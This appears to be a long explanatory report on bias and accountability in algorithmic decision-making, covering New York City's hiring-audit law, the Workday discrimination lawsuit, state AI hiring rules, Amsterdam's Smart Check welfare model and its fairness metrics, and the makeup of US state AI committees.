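In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (less than 5%) and notices about automated tools from 13 (just over 3%), although surveys suggest that such tools are widespread.

The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have given a tool's score slightly less weight than the interview, so that the law did not apply. Some may have sent their notices by email or posted their audit where the students did not find it. Others may have seen bad results and not published them, which would be a violation. In every case, an outsider finds no audit on the careers page. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot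 tell whether an employer violated the law or was not subject to it.

The problem arises because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. Two employers using identical software can have different duties, depending on how they describe its role. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann says many employers avoid the law by pointing to some human involvement. But recruiters may still follow the tool's recommendations, as participants in the résumé experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues usually did.

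Employers with the worst results have the most to lose by publishing them. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff win. This may be one reason 96% of the impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Those ratios come from employers that chose to publish, which are unlikely to be typical.

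### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116 in 44 reports. They covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Some employers posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

Many audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. Suppose 100 men and 100 women state their sex, and the tool selects 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. Another 50 men and 50 women leave the question blank, and the tool selects 30 of these men and 10 of these women. Counting everyone, it selected 80 of 150 men and 55 of 150 women, a ratio of 0.69. For the people who left the question blank, the auditor would see only that the tool selected 40 of 100. Gerchick and colleagues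 found that tools could often fail the four-fifths rule when missing answers were taken into account. The city does not let auditors infer missing race or sex, which avoids the errors of guessing from surnames but leaves the published ratio uncertain.

The city also lets an auditor pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, even if they are not hiring for similar jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling hid the adverse impact in single positions at pymetrics, and it can also hide adverse impact across an entire employer. Suppose a vendor's pool contains 10,000 men, of whom the tool selects 5,000, and 10,000 women, of whom it selects 4,800. The ratio is 0.96. One employer in the pool had 100 applicants of each sex, and the tool selected 50 of its men but only 10 of its women, a ratio of 0.20. That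 employer can still post the pooled ratio of 0.96 on its website. If the tool had selected 50 of its women instead of 10, the pooled ratio would have risen only to 0.968.

An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the audits do not cover age or disability. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) found that industry lobbying helped shape both this narrow focus and the definition of the tools covered, according to Gerchick and colleagues. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed.

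### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement during the law's first two years "ineffective". Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line, 75% never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

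The department had received very few complaints and had not looked into why. Applicants would find it hard to complain, because they would need to know that an employer used a tool and how much weight the employer gave its score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so no review of them could have found an employer that had failed to publish a required audit.

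The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints and closer checks of audits. It declined to study why people complain so rarely, to set up a process for finding unreported violations, or to investigate all the possible violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and seldom used it.

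### The claims against Workday

Workday sells recruiting software to other companies. More than 356 million applications went through its system in 2024, according to testimony cited in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

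Mobley and three other named plaintiffs allege that the software disadvantages Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They say that Workday trained its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce old biases, and Workday disputes this. They also say that the software could pick up on proxies for these traits. Mobley's résumé, for example, lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college. A rejection within hours suggests that software made the decision, but not that race was the reason.

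Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The case therefore rests on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if the harm is unintended.

Workday's main defence is that it does not hire applicants itself and that its customers decide how to sort, review and reject them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) also quotes the company as saying that its tools look only at qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability", and that it tests them rigorously.

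Federal law covers employers, employment agencies and the agents of either. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it recruited candidates for employers. But she accepted that it might be an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of advancing some candidates and rejecting others. If this theory holds, a vendor can be liable for bias in a tool that hundreds of employers use. New York's audit law, by contrast, places no duty on vendors.

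In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held Workday could be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers were liable. The state's law could protect applicants who live and apply elsewhere, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin let one plaintiff argue that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

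All these rulings concern whether the claims can go ahead. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### One case or 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join, and more than 15,000 have. She reasoned that common evidence can show whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, however much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The standard at that stage is low, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that courts look more closely after the two sides have exchanged evidence.

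Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree, HR Dive reports, but Lin ruled against the company in March 2026 and in July refused to let it appeal immediately. A higher court could still side with Workday later, which would end the federal age claims based on disparate impact.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring their case as a class action, which generally covers everyone affected unless they opt out. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says the three features at issue came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is "no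 evidence" that its AI ever scored the vast majority of the collective. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

If the court broke up the collective, each person could still sue alone. Few probably would, because one rejection is almost no evidence of bias and the statistical work needed to find a pattern is expensive. Yet the pymetrics findings give some support to Workday's argument that the court should look at individual jobs, since one figure for hundreds of employers could wrongly implicate some of them.

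### What the evidence could show

During discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must give the other relevant evidence, the plaintiffs can ask for material that no published audit contains. They could request individual applicants' scores, the models' training data and records of which employers turned on which features. Applicants cannot tell from a rejection email whether software scored them, so they need these records even to show that they belong in the case.

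Discovery can only produce records that exist, and Workday says the data it handed over do not include applicants' ages. It says the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. This is a serious gap in the age discrimination claim, which 15,000 people have joined.

Workday also compares 112 employers that had switched on one of the features with nearly 500 that had not. It says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcome from both groups, rejection or silence. This is weak evidence, because people who got the job had no reason to join the lawsuit. A more useful comparison would be how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on, but that would require knowing the applicants' ages.

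Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, could give applicants more access to the information companies hold about them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Eightfold, a hiring technology company, profiles and scores applicants without telling them enough about it. The plaintiffs rely on consumer-reporting law, which generally lets Americans see and dispute reports about themselves. An applicant could use that right to correct a mistake, but would need other people's scores to detect bias against a group.

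### Federal retreat and newer rules

The US government has largely stopped pursuing cases like Mobley's. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting the argument that Workday could be liable, but in April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and aims to end use of the theory as far as the law allows. According to the order, such liability pushes employers to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid lawsuits. Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an executive order cannot stop private lawsuits. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, expected fewer federal cases and more from states and private plaintiffs.

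States have adopted different rules:

| State | Main rule on AI in hiring |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 2026, employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. |
| California | Since October 2025, employers must keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. Courts may consider whether they tested for bias. |
| Connecticut | Since October 2026, employers cannot defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of an automated tool. Detailed notices to applicants become compulsory in October 2027. |

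Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but postponed it until June 2026 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Connecticut's law borrows from New York's but does not require audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The state may consider an employer's own bias tests when it judges a claim, which gives employers a reason to test but does not require them to publish anything.

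The EU AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk and will require developers to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, if they need it to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission removes one legal reason for developers not to ask applicants their race, but a similar one would not have helped New York's auditors much, because applicants can decline to answer.

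### The case against these duties

Some of the strongest criticism of Local Law 144 comes from people who want better audits. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also identifies problems with the law's data requirements and measures, although the writers' company sells software for complying with it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a standard format for audits. These would save researchers time but would not affect employers that consider themselves outside the law. The city could address this by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a hiring tool and, if so, why the law does not apply.

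Employers' lawyers emphasise the cost of compliance. Cunningham and Witt say a company that hires nationally has to list every tool, write different notices for different states, arrange audits for New York and negotiate with vendors for information. Illinois has postponed its detailed rules on notices, so employers there must tell staff about AI without knowing exactly what form the notice should take. Small employers probably feel these costs most, since they have fewer hires to spread them over.

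Some New York employers have responded by cutting back on AI tools, Columbia News Service reports. That would help applicants if the tools were more biased than the recruiters who replaced them. But the law does not require employers to publish comparable figures for human recruiters, so applicants cannot tell whether the tools were more biased.

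## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

While developing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications, Amsterdam measured the bias of the caseworkers who already screened them. The city also tested the model for bias, corrected it and asked welfare recipients for advice. In a 2023 trial on new applicants, the corrected model was biased in the opposite direction, and the city ended the project.

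Amsterdam gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Outsiders rarely get to examine a public system this closely. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of such systems in use. Data protection law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) reported on the investigation in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* for MIT Technology Review, which worked on it with Lighthouse.

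### Earlier Dutch systems

Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of cheating the childcare benefits system. The accusations pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A machine learning model had helped choose which parents to investigate, and critics objected that one of its inputs was whether a parent was a Dutch national. How much the model contributed is uncertain. Lighthouse Reports' 2023 investigation of Rotterdam says the extent of its role "remains unclear", but the organisation's *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm "a leading role".

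In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court decided that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and the right to privacy.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank all its welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. To test the effect of gender, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training records, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women scored higher, and similar tests showed higher scores for parents, young people and people who spoke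 poor Dutch. By the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random. Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but never used it. The city suspended the model in 2021 after other internal checks found bias that the city could not remove.

### How Smart Check scored applications

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and send doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, which may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019, was supposed to take over the caseworkers' first screening and flag fewer people, more accurately. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year.

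The model used 15 features, including previous benefits, income, assets, housing situation and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine because this type of model lets staff see which information led to a score. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy".

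The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. The city admitted that the investigators' verdicts were partly subjective, so the model could learn any prejudice in them. The records also covered only people already chosen for investigation. More than half of these people were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

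### The Participation Council's advice

In the fall of 2021, city employees presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council could advise the city but not stop the project. Its members wanted to know whether the model would help or harm them, and two more meetings did not reassure them. "We distrusted it from the start," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told Guo and colleagues.

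The council's advice led the developers to reduce the number of variables they were considering and remove some that could introduce bias, including age. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council had argued that it was discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud.

In March 2022 the council called on the city to stop the experiment. It wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that processing everyone's data was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure is roughly consistent with the city's own data, since caseworkers flagged about 7% of people and investigators found nothing wrong in more than half of those cases. The council also objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control, and stopped taking part.

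The city went ahead after its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told Guo and colleagues that the whole council was never going to support Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. That may explain the members' distrust, but it doesn't address their argument about proportion. The elected city council had even less influence, because officials told it about the project only in March 2023, the month they planned to start the pilot.

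Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the model's development. This is fair for the choice of variables, but the city rejected the council's advice on whether to build the model at all and continued for another 20 months.

### Four ways to measure the same bias

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as it was to wrongly flag people with a Western one. Caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

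How biased the model looks depends on what the wrong flags are divided by. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | flags ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrong flags as a share of everyone | wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags ÷ applicants who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
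| Share of flags that were wrong | wrong flags ÷ flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The figures imply that 47 of every 100 Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy, and that the model flagged 21 of them and 14 of the other 53. Of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 60 were investigation-worthy, and the model flagged 35 of them and 18 of the other 40.

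The false positive rate is therefore 14 out of 53 for Dutch applicants and 18 out of 40 for non-Dutch applicants, a wide gap. Dividing by all 100 applicants in each group narrows the gap because it ignores that fewer non-Dutch applicants could have been wrongly flagged. The last measure is the share of flags that were wrong, which is 14 out of 35 for Dutch applicants and 18 out of 53 for non-Dutch applicants. The non-Dutch share is lower because the model also correctly flagged many more non-Dutch applicants.

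The last three of the four measures depend on the investigators' verdicts. If investigators wrongly found fault with some non-Dutch applicants, some of the 35 "correct" flags were mistakes, and the model was more biased than the table shows.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, wrong flags as a share of everyone, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. Officials rejected the last measure because they thought it mostly measured the model's efficiency.

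### When the measures cannot all be equal

The choice mattered because two of these measures conflict whenever the groups differ in how many applications need investigating:

false positive rate = wrong flags as a share of everyone ÷ share of applicants who did not need investigating

If a model wrongly flags the same share of applicants in two groups, but the share who did not need investigating differs between the groups, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the model makes no wrong flags. Suppose the city had lowered the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, the same as the Dutch share. The false positive rate would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch ones. The model would have been fair by the city's measure, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have been more likely than a Dutch one to face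 an investigation.

The other three measures can all be equal across groups at once, because the share of flags that are wrong is the share of people wrongly flagged divided by the share flagged. A model with equal false positive rates can also equalize either the share flagged or the share of flags that are wrong, but not both.

A model with equal false positive rates can also catch a smaller share of the people who need investigating in one group. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B need investigating. The model wrongly flags 10 of the other 50 people in group A and 8 of the other 40 in group B, which is 20% of each. It correctly flags 30 people in group A and 24 in group B, so a quarter of the flags in each group are wrong. But it finds 60% of the people who need investigating in group A and only 40% of those in group B.

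When the groups differ in this way, nobody can close all the gaps between them, but a developer who starts with a poor model may still be able to narrow several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it writes that reducing bias on one measure will "invariably" increase it on another.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the first model, the city made some past investigations count more than others in training. Suppose the records cover 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them investigation-worthy. The developers could give these weights:

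| Past investigations | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted records, half of each group is investigation-worthy. This makes a feature less useful to the model if it predicts the outcome only because it is more common in one group. The numbers in this example are invented, but Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights in the same pattern.

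In testing, the correction worked on the city's chosen measure. The model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people with Western and non-Western nationalities, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the two groups now differed substantially more in the share of their flags that were wrong.

The correction covered only nationality, so it did not remove the bias against men. The first model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap. The city missed the gap because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

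Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned of a related problem in a letter to officials. Equal results for migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. An invented example shows how such a bias can stay hidden. Suppose there are 50 people in each of these groups:

| Wrongly flagged | Women | Men | Total |
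|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Migrant | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The totals show no bias by gender or by background, but the model is four times as likely to wrongly flag a migrant woman as a Dutch woman. Nobody knows whether Smart Check had a bias like this. The city shared totals for only one characteristic at a time, so the journalists could not check combinations. Checking combinations also requires a lot of data. Splitting 1,600 applications by gender, nationality, parenthood and four age bands would leave 32 groups averaging only 50 applications each.

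### The live pilot

Accounts of the pilot give different dates. Officials first planned to begin in March 2023. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, dates the pilot from April to July, while Openresearch.amsterdam gives April to August and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Guo and colleagues write that the pilot started with a limited set of applicants. The most likely explanation is that the city began with a few applications in April and used the model for all new ones from June.

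The accounts also disagree about what caseworkers did. Guo and colleagues write that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register entry largely resolves this. The model labelled each application first, and an enforcement employee then checked the ones it had flagged. Other staff handled the rest and could still send them to the investigators. People were therefore involved throughout, but no caseworker independently screened the same applications. Employees may also have been influenced by seeing the label first, as participants in the résumé experiment were, although the city trained them to guard against this.

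Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Its flags were correct about as often as those of the old process.

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about wrong flags is hard to reconcile with the figures from Lighthouse Reports. In those figures, the model flagged more people than the old method and a similar share of its flags were correct, so it must also have wrongly flagged more people. The Lighthouse Reports figures are better evidence because they come from the city's counts for each group.

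### Why the bias may have changed direction

The low threshold probably explains most of the extra investigations. If half of the training records are investigation-worthy, a score of 0.56 should mean a 56% chance that an application like those in the records needs investigating. Among ordinary applications, where perhaps 7% do, the same evidence is much weaker:

(0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) ≈ 0.096

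These are odds of about 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. The calculation makes the unlikely assumption that the two sets of applications differ only in how many need investigating, but it shows why a threshold suited to past investigations could flag too many new applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. Lighthouse Reports considers the reversed bias harder to explain.

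The new applicants may have differed from the people in the earlier data, which the city had used to choose weights that would cancel the measured bias. If the features that stood in for nationality were less closely linked to it in 2023, the same weights would have overcorrected and reversed the bias.

The gap may also have been partly due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, that probability would be between 3% and 4%. Calling the evidence of bias "inconclusive" is therefore reasonable if wrong flags were fairly rare.

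The people who judged the flags could also have contributed. The pilot was biased against the same groups as the caseworkers had been. In the earlier test, experts specially reinvestigated the flagged applications, while in the pilot, staff judged them as part of their normal work. If those staff were more inclined to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, they would have judged fewer of the flags on those applicants to be wrong.

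De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In the first version of the example, the city would need roughly 6,100 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At the pilot's pace, another year would have brought the total to between 5,400 and 8,000, so the extra time might have settled whether the gap was real. It would also have exposed thousands more people to a model that might be discriminating against them. It would have been safer to score applications in the background and have caseworkers decide without seeing the scores. That would also have let the city compare the model with human screening again.

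### Returning to caseworkers

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and its usefulness was unproven. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the elected council agreed in April 2024. (One Lighthouse Reports account dates the decision to the fall of 2024, but the organization's detailed methodology gives November 2023.) Groot Wassink said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

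Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told Guo and colleagues that stopping the project was "a bit like no decision", because the old process has biases too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Weeks before the pilot ended, the city government had made a similar argument in a letter to the city's auditors, writing that a well-designed algorithm could reduce bias and that bias in human decisions was at least as hard to detect (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

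This is a good argument for measuring and correcting the caseworkers' bias, but a weaker one for keeping Smart Check, which had not proved fairer or more accurate than the caseworkers. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

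In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms and urged agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited systems for government ministries, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions.

A ban would not address bias in human enforcement. In October 2026 Dutch media reported on an internal study of fraud files at UWV, the national agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. In the district that includes Amsterdam, people with non-Dutch surnames accounted for 44% of the files but 74% of the fines, according to Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft*. They received about 3.6 times as many fines per file as people with Dutch surnames. The figures do not show whether the offences were similar. UWV said the data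 and method were not good enough to support conclusions and that it was waiting for a broader study, according to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026).

Amsterdam has only limited means of detecting such a pattern among its own staff. Groot Wassink described them to the elected council in a mid-2024 letter, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*. Over three years, the welfare department had received 301 complaints about how staff treated people, but it did not sort them by type, and only four since 2020 had "discrimination" in their description. The letter acknowledges that a new satisfaction measure would not reveal discrimination either.

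The letter also announced a more promising plan to check randomly chosen cases as well as those that staff find suspicious. Random checks would show how often each group's cases contain problems, so the city could tell whether staff were singling out some groups without good reason. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed that report several times.

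## Who sits on US state and city AI committees

Most US states have committees that study AI and recommend how the state should use or regulate it, a much broader job than that of Amsterdam's Participation Council, which advised on a single model. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for a committee in every state, using up to 64 Google searches per state. They found committees in 31 states, and 18 of those had published a report.

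The committees' advice can shape legislation. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a study by Parinandi and colleagues in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. That doesn't show that the committees caused the laws, since states that want to regulate AI may also be more likely to set up committees.

### Bias in the state reports

The researchers recorded every risk the committees named in the 18 reports. They matched these risks to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 publications, and compared how often each one came up.

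| Risk | Research publications | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 33% | 50% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |

The committees raised discrimination about as often as researchers did, but they raised unequal performance about three times as often. Even with only 18 reports, chance would rarely produce a difference that large. However, a single sentence could count towards both risks. One example from the study is a statement that biased training data can lead to unequal outcomes.

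The percentages are also a weak measure of how seriously the committees took bias, because even a passing mention counted. Seven of the 18 didn't name discrimination as a risk. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, committees that discussed biased algorithms tended to reduce the problem to assessing the risks of individual models. Such an assessment might find that a model makes more mistakes about one group, but it wouldn't settle whether an agency should use a model at all, which was the Participation Council's main objection in Amsterdam. The state committees hardly considered slowing down or refusing AI.

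The reports also covered the benefits of AI more fully than the risks. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly it covered benefits in a given sector, and scored risks separately on the same scale. For government services, the 18 reports scored 30 out of 36 in total on benefits and 21 on risks.

### Whom New Jersey's committee heard

Several committees called for more inclusive governance, but they meant different things by it. Wisconsin's committee wanted workers to "have a seat at the table". Connecticut's proposed a permanent advisory committee of people from industry, universities and government, which would leave out unions and community groups.

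New Jersey's committee wrote that the state should promote inclusivity and prioritise underserved communities. The committee drew on 35 outside participants. Migineishvili and colleagues count 19 from industry, including Microsoft and start-ups, 11 from universities and three from civic groups, and leave two unclassified. One of the three civic participants was affiliated with a governmental organisation. Even if both unclassified participants came from civic groups, those groups would have supplied only five of the 35, or 14%.

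These 35 people contributed to the report but were not voting members, so the count shows whom the committee heard, not who made the decisions or how much influence each person had. Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that industry, government and universities played the central role in most states, based on what the committees wrote about their own work. They did not count the seats in every state or interview any committee members.

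### Reserved seats in Washington State

Washington State's task force gave labour and community groups a larger formal role. The legislature created it in 2024, and the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists its 19 members by the group each represents. Four are legislators, four come from state offices and one is a police chief. Four represent business (software, technology associations, retail and hospitality) and one represents universities. The other five represent organised labour (one), community advocates (three) and the LGBTQ+ community (one). If those five voted together, they would need five more votes for a majority.

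Some members in community or advocacy seats work for companies. The LGBTQ+ member, Leah Koshiyama, is a senior director at the software company Salesforce. Koshiyama can still speak for LGBTQ+ people, but rules for AI developers could affect Salesforce. Paula Sardinas, one of the community advocates, runs the company FMS Global Strategies, although the Washington State AI Task Force (2024) listed Sardinas under the WA Build Back Black Alliance in its first report. Counted by employer, companies and business associations have at least six members, compared with four counted by seat.

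The Washington State AI Task Force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025) made two main recommendations on bias. Developers would have to publish information about the origin, quality and diversity of their training data and explain how they process it to reduce errors and bias. Companies that build or use high-risk AI would have to adopt safeguards and disclose how they manage risks. The task force also wanted the state to consider banning some high-risk uses.

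Publishing information about training data could show that a group is largely missing from it, but finding out how the finished system treats people requires records of real decisions, as it did at pymetrics.

By July 2026 the task force had made 11 recommendations, and the legislature had enacted four in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026). Those four concern companion chatbots, insurers' approval of medical treatment, police disclosure of AI use, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and they do not include either of the two main recommendations on bias.

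It is hard to tell how much difference the reserved seats made. The task force's subcommittees held more than 75 meetings, and the task force sent draft recommendations to more than 300 stakeholders before voting in public, so ideas could come from many people. Committees in other states also raised concerns about bias, including some that apparently heard little from community groups.

### New York City's task force

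New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, which worked from 2018 to 2019, was the first of its kind in the United States. It was supposed to discuss the software that city agencies use to make decisions or to help their staff make them. Advocates for affected communities had seats on the task force but received very little information about this software.

The city council first considered a much stronger measure. In August 2017, council member James Vacca, who had been unable to answer constituents' questions about such systems, introduced a bill that would have required agencies to publish their source code and let the public test it. City officials said this would be hard to carry out and could create security risks. By December the council had dropped all the disclosure requirements and kept only a task force.

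This history comes from *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" that critics published alongside the official one. Its editor, Rashida Richardson, worked at the AI Now Institute, a research group co-founded by task force member Meredith Whittaker. The account therefore comes from people involved in the dispute, though the official report confirms much of it.

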